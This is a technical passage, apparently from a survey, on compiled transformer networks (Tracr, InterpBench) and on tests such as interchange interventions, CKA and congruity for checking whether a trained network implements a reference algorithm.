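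The way Tracr builds its heads partly determines the encodings. Queries and keys must be one-hot because the scores come from a lookup table, while a quantity that a head averages over several positions must be a number. `target_pos` serves as a key, so it is one-hot. *ALTA*, a later compiler for programs with loops, also uses one-hot vectors for categorical variables. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes a modified version of ALTA that stores a two-valued variable in a single coordinate as 0 or 1, which reduces the number of weights without changing the program.

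Hard switching seems common when someone writes rules into weights, with or without a compiler. Goworek and colleagues report that language models asked to write a game-playing network first specify what each hidden unit should compute, then set the weights to match. In the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote, only 6 of the 32 first-layer units do anything, and the second-layer units behave much like on/off switches.

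It is harder to tell whether the BOS trick for counting is an artefact of the compiler. The program specifies only a count, which suggests that the detour through 1/(1 + w) comes from the compiler. But Weiss and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to report how often each token occurs in a string that starts with a BOS token. Its attention closely resembled the pattern in their program, with each token attending to its own copies and to the BOS token, although they had not trained it to imitate that pattern. The comparison was by eye and covers only attention, so the later arithmetic might differ, but it's a reason not to dismiss everything beneath the level of the program as an artefact.

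### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues also applied gradient descent to their compiled networks, under tight restrictions, to study superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a layer that discards negative values recovers the first feature. When the first two are active together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both appear half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time.

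A Tracr network has no superposition, since every variable has its own subspace. To induce it, Lindner and colleagues squeezed the D coordinates of the residual stream into d, using a matrix W with D rows and d columns. Each layer's output goes through W before it joins the residual stream, and each layer reads the stream back through Wᵀ. A layer that used to read a vector r now reads

r W Wᵀ.

If d is smaller than D, the matrix W Wᵀ cannot be the identity. Its entries are the dot products between the compressed directions of the variables. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each variable is preserved, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much one variable leaks into another.

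They used the same W at every layer, froze all the other weights and trained W alone for 300,000 steps. The loss for an input x was

loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²,

where f is the output of the compiled network, hᵢ is the output of its i-th layer, and the hats mark the compressed network. The first term rewards the right answer and the second rewards getting there by the same internal steps. Both had equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results.

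They first compressed `frac_prevs`, the program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has 14 coordinates, 12 for the input embeddings and one each for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Compressing it to 6 dimensions did essentially no harm, but performance began to drop with fewer than 6.

Because they knew what all 14 original coordinates meant, they could check how each one was represented. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the answer (the marker for the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. The markers for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" vanished, since the program treats those letters the same. The position markers ended up in superposition, which makes sense because only one of them is active at any position. `is_x` also partly overlapped with the marker for "x", which carries nearly the same information at a different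 depth of the network. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones in this way.

The compressed `frac_prevs` network is a smaller version of what the engineer built. The compressed `sort_unique` network, by contrast, sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs did not match those of the compiled network. Lindner and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity stayed around 0.8.

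They traced the gap to `target_pos`. The compiled network stores a target position as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network seemed to store it as a number along a single dimension. This is a change of encoding in the sense of the previous section.

There are good reasons to think the algorithm largely survived. The discrepancy is in one of the program's named variables, which still depends on the tokens and still comes before the final move. The layers that compare and move the numbers kept their compiled weights, because training could change only W. Cosine similarity compares activations, so it falls whenever an encoding changes. A value of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a fifth of the algorithm is gone, since every step of the program could remain under a different encoding.

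The evidence is still indirect, because Lindner and colleagues compared layer outputs and did not copy a target position from one run into another to see whether the number moved to a different place. The second head also can't rely entirely on the target position. A head's scores are linear in the keys, so if a key contained only a target position t, the score for a given place would have the form at + b. That is always highest at the largest or smallest t, so the head could never pick out the middle one of three numbers. Since the network sorts almost perfectly, the keys must contain further information, perhaps traces of the tokens.

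Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for what each part of the network represents. They also see an opportunity to learn how networks naturally store information, without reverse-engineering a whole model. Gradient descent replaced the engineer's encoding even though it started from the engineer's weights, could change only one matrix, and had a loss term that rewarded preserving the layers. A researcher who required one-hot target positions as evidence of the sorting program could therefore reject a trained network that runs it.

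### Training a compiled network on a new task

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to a compiled algorithm when the goal changes. They used Tracr to build a network that counts one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it (trained it further, with small steps) to count a different letter.

Their training data could contain a shortcut. Suppose the network originally counts "a", the new task is to count "b", and every training string has exactly two more "b"s than "a"s. Gradient descent could build a new counter for "b", or it could keep the old one and add 2. The second solution fits the training data perfectly but gives the wrong count for almost all other strings.

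Jain and colleagues ran similar experiments on networks that had learned to count from strings in an artificial grammar. Across these settings, fine-tuning rarely altered the original ability much. It usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the old task, often brought the old behaviour back. A linear readout could still recover the answers to the old task from inside the network.

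So an algorithm already in the weights can survive a good deal of further training, even when the outputs suggest that it has gone. However, fine-tuning in these experiments used learning rates ten to a thousand times smaller than is usual in the original training, which favours survival by making large changes less likely. The experiments also did not test whether training from random weights would have found Tracr's way of counting.

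### Training a network to follow the program's attention

Weiss and colleagues instead started from random weights and used the program to supervise training. In the attention-supervision experiment mentioned earlier, the extra loss term was the squared difference between each attention pattern and the one the program prescribes. This term was small, so they multiplied it by 100. They trained one network per task for 250 epochs.

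| Task | Accuracy without attention supervision (best of four networks) | Accuracy with it (one network) |
|---|---|---|
| Double-histogram | 99.58% | 99.9% |
| Sorting | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 95.99% | 99.9% |

The unsupervised networks trained for only 100 epochs and sorted symbols from a larger alphabet (100 instead of 52), so the two columns are not a controlled comparison. The attention patterns differ more than the accuracies. Without supervision, they did not match the program's on any of the three tasks.

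Sorting gives some idea of what method a transformer learns when it isn't steered toward a particular one. The RASP program needs two layers, one to find the target positions and one to move the tokens. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers with a single layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy, and 99.9% with twice as many heads. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the whole input, which suggests that they use a different method from the program's. A head that attends to everything can collect a tally of every symbol, and the feed-forward layer at each place can then work out the output from the tally without finding any number's target position. For [3, 1, 2, 1], the tally is two 1s, one 2 and one 3, so the first two places get 1, the third gets 2 and the last gets 3.

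This is a version of bucket sort, and it relies on the alphabet being small enough to keep a tally for each symbol. The RASP program doesn't assume a small alphabet, so it is more general than the training data required, and gradient descent apparently found a simpler solution. Weiss and colleagues inferred this from attention maps, so it is plausible but not established. If it's right, the supervised sorting network learned the program's attention pattern because the extra loss term ruled out bucket sort.

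Attention supervision also constrains only where each head attends, so a network could satisfy the extra term perfectly with encodings completely unlike Tracr's.

### How realistic compiled networks are

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their networks. Language models output probabilities, and parts of them work by making some next words slightly more likely and others slightly less. RASP was designed for tasks with a definite answer and can't describe these adjustments. Tracr also wastes space by reserving room for a variable in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. Its layers come from hand-written matrices, which look very different from learned ones.

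They think better compilers could fix many of these problems, for example by training each layer separately and then assembling the results. But they expect compiled networks always to be simpler than learned ones and to fit more neatly with how researchers already think about transformers. That neatness can make a method look better than it is. A method might also depend on features that real models have and compiled ones lack, in which case its failure on a Tracr network would prove little.

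Some later work has made the compilation more exact or the resulting network more like a trained one. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) notes that Tracr only approximates elementwise operations, and shows how to compile C-RASP, the counting dialect mentioned earlier, exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces Tracr's large lookup tables with short lists of rules, but keeps near-binary attention and leaves out layer normalization. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, the InterpBench collection drops the linear projection and instead trains its compressed networks to respond to interventions as the originals do.

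Another line of work puts compiled mechanisms inside real language models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained model to reproduce a compiled network's internal representations layer by layer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits directly into pretrained weights, without using gradients. This requires dropping several of Tracr's assumptions, because current models normalize their vectors, often have no biases in their feed-forward layers, and encode position differently.

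Earlier projects compiled a processor and a file system into models of the Qwen family. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) instead compiles a trained network into a host model. The network was first trained under constraints that let the host reproduce its calculations exactly. The researchers know exactly which calculations they have put into the host, but they may not know what algorithm those calculations carry out, because the network learned its weights from data.

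## Tests of whether a trained network matches a reference

The missing check on the compressed sorting network is to copy a target position from one run into another and see whether a number moves. This is an interchange intervention, one of four kinds of test for comparing a trained network with a reference.

| Test | What the researcher does | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Copies an activation from one run into another and compares the new output with the program's | Same algorithm, for the variables tested and under a stated alignment map |
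| Replacement | Puts hand-written weights in place of a trained part, or removes whatever an explanation leaves out | Same behaviour of that part, in the encoding that the rest of the network reads |
| Representation similarity | Compares two networks' activations on the same inputs | Similar encodings, whether or not the networks use them |
| Congruity | Checks whether two networks differ more than variants of one network do | Same algorithm, without saying which one |

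None of the four establishes that two networks have the same weights up to symmetry, which requires comparing the weights themselves.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The reference program computes a + b and then adds c. Suppose a researcher suspects that an activation L in the network holds a + b.

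The researcher runs the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. Running it on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), gives a different value of L. The researcher then repeats the first run but replaces L with its value from the second. In the program, the same swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and adding 3 gives 12, so the network should also output 12.

An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping the sum of any two inputs raises the answer by 6. A source such as (7, 5, 4) separates the possibilities:

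| What the network takes from L | Output with L from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L from (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree:

interchange accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = P(b; V ← s)].

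The sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a dataset D. N is the network, P is the program, and V is the program's variable, here a + b. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The result depends on the alignment map, which assigns each variable in the program a set of network activations and a function that computes the variable's value from them. If the swaps succeed for every variable and every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing one of the program's variables always has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network.

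If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so interchange accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still fail the stricter test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs and two intermediate variables. The network is correct on all four possible inputs, but six of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs of inputs for each variable) give an output that differs from the program's. Its interchange accuracy is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

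A swap works the same way whether L stores a + b as a single number or as a one-hot vector, so the test checks the algorithm rather than the encoding. It is therefore well suited to the compressed sorting network, whose encoding had changed.

A swap also gives better evidence than a probe, which is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Swapping that information would leave the output unchanged, which would show that the network doesn't use it.

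Geiger and colleagues' main experiment used a reference that existed before anyone looked inside the networks. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The correct labels came from a program that works through the sentences phrase by phrase, and the researchers tested simplified versions of that program against two trained networks. BERT, a pretrained transformer, reached 88% accuracy and partly matched the program's structure. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, from random weights. It reached 46% and did not match. The LSTM result is unsurprising, since a network that gets most answers wrong is unlikely to be running a correct program. BERT's partial match is more informative, because BERT could have reached the same accuracy in some other way.

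### Finding the right activations

Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating the activations before the swap. In the method, called distributed alignment search, gradient descent looks for k directions along which swaps have the effect that the program requires. If those directions are the columns of a matrix R, at right angles and of length 1, the swap replaces the base activation h(b) with

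h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b)).

This copies the part of the source activation that lies along the k directions and leaves the rest alone.

A low score may mean that the program is wrong or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers have to work out which alignments to test and can miss a structure that is there. A more flexible alignment map reduces this risk but makes a high score less meaningful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that alignment maps between networks and algorithms always exist if their form is unrestricted.

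Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the three-number experiment on the language model GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched each of its 12 layers for 256 directions that held a given quantity.

Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, all three partial sums matched imperfectly, and a + b matched best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to a, but not c, when it processes b.

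One program scored perfectly at every layer, even at layers where the network had not started to add. Its single intermediate variable, a + b + c, is the answer itself, so every network with the right behaviour fits the program. The perfect score means that 256 directions were enough to carry everything that affects the answer, but we can't infer from it how the network adds.

Imperfect scores are harder to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the program might be mostly right, or the network might use a different method that the program misrepresents. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a network can be at different stages of a computation for different inputs. They therefore assign groups of inputs to different programs and leave the rest to the trivial program, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. They call the share of inputs assigned to the other programs the strength of the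 explanation.

On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single program could explain more than about half the inputs if every swap had to succeed. One combination of programs explained 75% and another 88%. These figures probably overstate the method's success somewhat, because it groups inputs using the same swaps on which it then measures success. A fairer test would be to predict a new input's group before doing any swaps with it.

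### Replacing or removing parts

A more direct test of an explanation is to build the part it describes and put it into the trained network. Someone who understands how a group of neurons works should be able to write its weights by hand, and the network should still perform well with them.

Two early studies did something close to this. In both, the researchers analyzed the trained network first, so the results are evidence about whether their explanation was right, not about whether the network rediscovered a hand-built circuit.

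In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some neurons in its early layers respond to curves, each most strongly at a particular orientation. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from line and edge detectors. They then built a small network by hand on the same principles and showed both networks synthetic curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded much like the learned ones.

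Similar responses are good evidence that the hand-built neurons compute nearly the same function of the image. Transplanting them into the network is a stricter test, because later layers depend on receiving the curve neurons' output in a particular format. Hand-built neurons would fail this test if they carried the right information in the wrong format, or if their small errors added up in later layers.

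Later studies of the same curve neurons questioned whether single neurons were the right parts to copy. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features, and found curve detectors that do not appear among the individual neurons. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the neurons cover orientations only coarsely, and the autoencoder features fill most of the gaps but still use a separate feature for each small range of orientations. Its method instead learned a single block of directions that covers every orientation. Some patterns in this block repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why certain curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. An engineer who copied the neurons one by one could therefore reproduce all their responses without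 noticing that the layer represents orientation as one continuous variable.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They concluded that the network represents the numbers as waves of a few key frequencies, and tested this explanation by removing frequencies. Removing the key ones reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% improved it slightly.

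In this experiment, if removing the key frequencies ruins performance, the network needs them, and if removing the rest does no harm, it needs no others. But any method that uses the same frequencies would pass both tests, however it combines them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how the feed-forward layer computes outputs of the form their algorithm requires.

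*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later checked the same account against a set of formal axioms. It breaks the account into three steps: encoding the two numbers as waves, combining them into waves of the sum, and picking the most likely answer. The first two steps produce continuous values, so the checks must first round them to a finite set of values. Two of the axioms guard against this rounding changing the final answers.

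Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes removal more systematic. An explanation of a network's behaviour implies that some activations can be replaced with activations from certain other inputs without affecting that behaviour. The researcher makes these replacements and measures whether the behaviour persists. Redwood Research applied this method to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

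A successful replacement gives more evidence about the algorithm when the parts are smaller, because the engineer has to reproduce more of the intermediate quantities. Replacing the entire network with a hand-built one compares only behaviour. Even with small parts, the test doesn't check how each part works inside. In the earlier example, either of the two feed-forward layers that flagged duplicates could replace the other and pass the test, although their weights differ.

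### Comparing activations directly

Researchers measure representation similarity by running the same inputs through two networks, recording the activations and comparing them. This requires no program or intervention.

Linear measures ask how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's. The version in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Sun and Toneva, is

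d = max( min_A ‖A H₁ − H₂‖, min_B ‖H₁ − B H₂‖ ),

where H₁ and H₂ are the two networks' activations, and A and B are linear maps that may not lengthen any vector. Taking the larger of the two errors means that both directions have to work. The limit on length has an odd consequence. If one network's activations are exactly twice the other's, the distance is above zero, although rescaling of this kind need not affect what a network computes.

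Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, doesn't fit a map. Each network's activations determine a table of how similar its responses to each pair of inputs are, and CKA measures the agreement between the two tables. In the linear version,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are matrices of activations with one row per input and one column per unit, and each column is shifted to have mean zero. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when the activations are rotated or all rescaled by the same factor.

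Either kind of measure can be misleading about function. The same algorithm can use either of the two tally encodings from earlier, the single number or the one-hot vector. But if the tallies 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the CKA between the two encodings is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is far from 1.

The opposite error can be much larger. Suppose each of two networks has two units. The first unit holds the same irrelevant quantity in both networks, such as the average brightness of an image. The second holds the quantity that determines the network's answer, which is unrelated between the two networks. If the irrelevant quantity has ten times the standard deviation of the deciding ones and is unrelated to them, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, so the networks look almost identical even though their answers are unrelated.

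Like probes, these measures detect information without testing whether the network uses it. They are still useful for comparing encodings, especially when an interchange test has already shown that both networks use the encoded variable.

### Congruity: comparing against variants of the same network

A distance between two networks is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two networks with the same algorithm would be. Sun and Toneva's congruity score supplies that comparison. For networks 1 and 2, the procedure is:

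1. Make variants of network 1 that keep its mechanism, and do the same for network 2.
2. Count 1 if a version of network 1 is at least as close to another version of network 1 as to a version of network 2, and 0 otherwise.
3. Make the same comparison starting from network 2, and add the two results.
4. Repeat many times and average the totals to get s, which lies between 0 and 2. The congruity is 1 − |s − 1|.

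If the two networks have the same mechanism, and the variants sample its possible forms evenly, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s and the congruity are both about 1. If variants of one network are always closer to each other than to the other network, s is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the score on the duplicate-detection task described earlier, where they knew the right answer because they had written the six programs:

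| Program | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sort, take the differences between neighbours, check that all are equal |
| 2 | Sort in descending order, add each number's position, check that all results are equal |
| 3 | Sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, check that all sums are equal |
| 4 | Sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | Check whether any two numbers are equal, then add neighbours and compare the sums |
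| 6 | Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers, check whether any two counts are equal |

(Read literally, program 1 also accepts ten copies of the same number, since all the differences are then 0. A random test would almost never include such a list.)

The 100 variants of each program had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and 32 to 2,048 dimensions, so the score could not simply reflect equal size. Networks for the same program scored high. The average score of 0.43 among the sorting programs means that variants of the same program were closer to each other than to variants of a different program in about 79% of comparisons. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting means that this was true in about 99.5% of comparisons.

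The score is near zero even though program 6 shares its first step with the standard RASP sorting method. Sun and Toneva explain that the level of detail depends entirely on how the researcher makes the variants. To ignore a difference, the researcher has to include variants that differ in that way.

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the "John and Mary" sentences. Nobody had trained variants of these models, so they made ten variants of each by replacing the outputs of attention heads that earlier studies had found irrelevant to the task. The replacement outputs came from a sentence in which the two names had swapped places.

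The high scores within each family and low scores between families fit the claim that the families use different mechanisms. But models in one family also share much of their architecture and training, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they run. The variants can't rule this out, because each keeps its original model's relevant heads and therefore much of its encoding. Sun and Toneva also could not explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

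The method depends on first finding components that don't matter. This is easier than finding the smallest set of components that does the task, which is computationally intractable in general. Researchers can test components one at a time, and standard methods give quick estimates. But two heads may be redundant, so that removing either one does no harm and both look irrelevant, while removing both breaks the network. A variant that changes both would no longer have the original mechanism, and the comparisons would be meaningless. Checking that each variant still performs the task would catch this case, but it would miss a variant that gets the right answer through a different mechanism.

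The theory behind the score has a related limit. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations put an upper bound on how different two algorithms' sets of implementations can be, but the bound also includes the spread within each set. If networks can implement an algorithm in many very different ways, similar activations therefore guarantee little about how similar the two sets are.

A researcher could use congruity to test for rediscovery by comparing variants of a compiled program with variants of an ordinarily trained network. The calibration did not include this comparison, because all 600 networks were trained with a loss that held each of them to one of the six programs. An ordinarily trained network might use a seventh method or a mixture of the six, and the score would then show only that it differs from each reference.

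### Calibrating the tests on networks with known programs

Compiled networks are the obvious place to check these tests, but their weights are unrealistic. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, leaves the unused components at zero. A tool might find the right parts of such a network only because the unused components are zero.

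Interchange interventions can be used to make better examples. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced interchange intervention training, in which the researcher fixes the alignment map before training. The loss then penalizes the network whenever a swap leads to a different output from the program's. The weights are still learned by gradient descent, but the researcher specifies in advance what certain components must do.

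Gupta and colleagues found a loophole, which they illustrate with the function 3x + 2. Suppose one component computes 3x + 2 as intended, two others compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra components cancel, so the network is always correct. They still cancel when the researcher swaps the intended component, because both still come from the base input, so the network passes every swap in the training. But copying the component x from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, even though that component is supposed to have no effect.

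Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole by swapping the other components too. It adds the term

Σ loss(y(b), N(b; U ← s)),

where U is a component outside the intended circuit and y(b) is the correct answer for the base input. Any swap of U that changes the answer raises the loss. A third term rewards correct answers when there is no swap at all.

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the mechanism that researchers had proposed for the "John and Mary" task. The networks have up to four heads per layer, more than the programs need, so that some heads lie outside the circuit. Gupta's team evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail, after training each until every swap in a validation set gave the right result. Components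 outside the circuit had little effect on the output of these networks, but often had a large effect in networks trained without the strict term.

The strictly trained networks also resemble ordinarily trained ones more closely than Tracr networks do. For the `frac_prevs` program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one matrix across three networks. The distribution in the strictly trained network was close to that in an ordinarily trained one, while the Tracr network's was very different. They also ran ACDC, an automatic method that finds a circuit by testing which connections matter, on 11 tasks. Its results on ordinary networks were closer to those on the strictly trained networks than to those on the Tracr networks. Both checks are indirect, and neither shows that a network trained without the program would have learned it.

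Better examples can change how tools compare. Earlier comparisons, mostly using circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between ACDC and a rival called subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But part of its advantage could come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and they noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded.

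Even the known answers are somewhat uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. The strict loss allows this, since a component that always adds the same constant passes every swap, but removing it can change the output. Researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as unreliable, because it can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Gupta and colleagues accept that the result may also mean their circuits are not entirely accurate.

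The InterpBench paper describes its benchmark as a minimum standard: a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks should not be trusted on large language models. The gradient problem suggests an exception, because a method could fail on InterpBench for reasons that do not apply to ordinary networks. A method that passes may also still fail on a language model, because each InterpBench network is tiny and performs one task, while a language model has many mechanisms that share the same components.

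InterpBench is an unusually favourable setting for interchange tests because its training loss rewards networks for passing them. The intended variables sit in whole heads and feed-forward layers, and a good alignment map exists by design. Researchers have neither advantage in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, where Pîslar and colleagues found several partial sums and no clean match.

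## Whether any test can single out one algorithm

Critics of interchange tests worry that too many programs can pass them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An interchange test accepts an algorithm if, under some alignment map, swapping the network's activations changes its output as the algorithm predicts.
2. Researchers can choose from a huge number of alignment maps.
3. Among these maps, incompatible algorithms can each find one under which they pass.
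4. So a pass does not show which of these algorithms the network runs.

The first two premises describe common practice, since researchers usually search for a map instead of fixing one in advance. The argument depends on the third, which does not follow from the second because all the maps that work might point to the same algorithm. The argument also requires the algorithms to be incompatible, since two descriptions of one computation at different levels of detail can both be right.

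### Listing every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested the third premise on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units, and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first worked from the network to the algorithm. They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

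They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for units that behaved like each formula's intermediate values under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

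These counts overstate how many different algorithms there are. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the formulas that passed, which were 4 out of 56. One is

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B),

and another is

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)).

Two of the formulas describe the same calculation with 0 and 1 exchanged in the hidden units. The other two are a similar pair that compute XOR one layer earlier and then combine it with A OR B, a step that never changes the answer in a normal run. Counting mappings also means counting one formula in two places as two explanations. The location matters for editing the network but may not matter for deciding whether the network rediscovered a formula.

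### An XOR network that fits two gate diagrams

A network with two hidden units shows where some of the extra labellings come from. Let

h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1),

and let the network output 1 if the score h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

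If any activation above 0.5 counts as 1, h₁ is A OR B, and h₂ is A AND B. But the last gate could be either of two:

- Diagram 1: the output is 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0.
- Diagram 2: the output is 1 if OR and AND differ.

The diagrams give different outputs only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which no input produces. Both are therefore consistent with every activation in the table.

The same thing happens in a circuit for which Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings. One of its units takes its input from a NAND unit and a NOR unit. This unit's label could be "NAND or NOR" or just "NAND", because the NOR unit never outputs 1 when the NAND unit outputs 0. Moving the threshold at which an activation counts as 1 produces more labels.

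An interchange intervention can create the missing case. If a researcher runs the small network on (0, 0) but copies h₂ from a run on (1, 1), then h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1 and the score is −2. The network outputs 0, as diagram 1 predicts, while diagram 2 predicts 1. There are 32 possible swaps, 16 for each hidden unit. Diagram 1 predicts the output correctly for all of them. Diagram 2 gets only two wrong, so it has an interchange accuracy of 93.75% even though it is the wrong diagram.

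### What an unrestricted alignment map can do

This swap rejects diagram 2 only because the alignment map is fixed, with h₁ standing for OR and h₂ for AND. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* considers maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The function rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of them to each variable in the program. A swap exchanges the new coordinates, and the reverse function turns the result back into activations.

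In the XOR network, such a map can leave the three combinations that occur in normal runs unchanged and send the fourth, "OR is 0, AND is 1", to activations that never occur in those runs, such as h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 0. The score there is 1.3, so the network outputs 1, which matches Diagram 2. Diagram 2 now passes all 32 swaps because of the map, although the network has not changed.

The paper's main theorem generalizes this trick. If a network meets five conditions, every algorithm for its task passes every interchange test under some alignment map:

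- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- For each layer and each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

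In the proof, the map encodes each activation that occurs so that any single coordinate identifies it. This is possible because the activations form a list, while each coordinate can take any real value. Whichever coordinate the researcher assigns to a variable therefore determines its value. A swap combines coordinates from different runs into a code that no run produces. The map sends that code to unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

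The second condition can fail because a ReLU layer can give two inputs the same activations. But the paper also proves that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it if their activations have unlimited precision.

A map that exists might still be impossible to find, so the researchers trained flexible maps by gradient descent. One task was to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same truth value. A program that makes both comparisons reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights when they used their most flexible map. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the "John and Mary" example, using a program with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. This program matched randomly initialized models of every size perfectly, and it also aligned with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters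 that had never learned the task.

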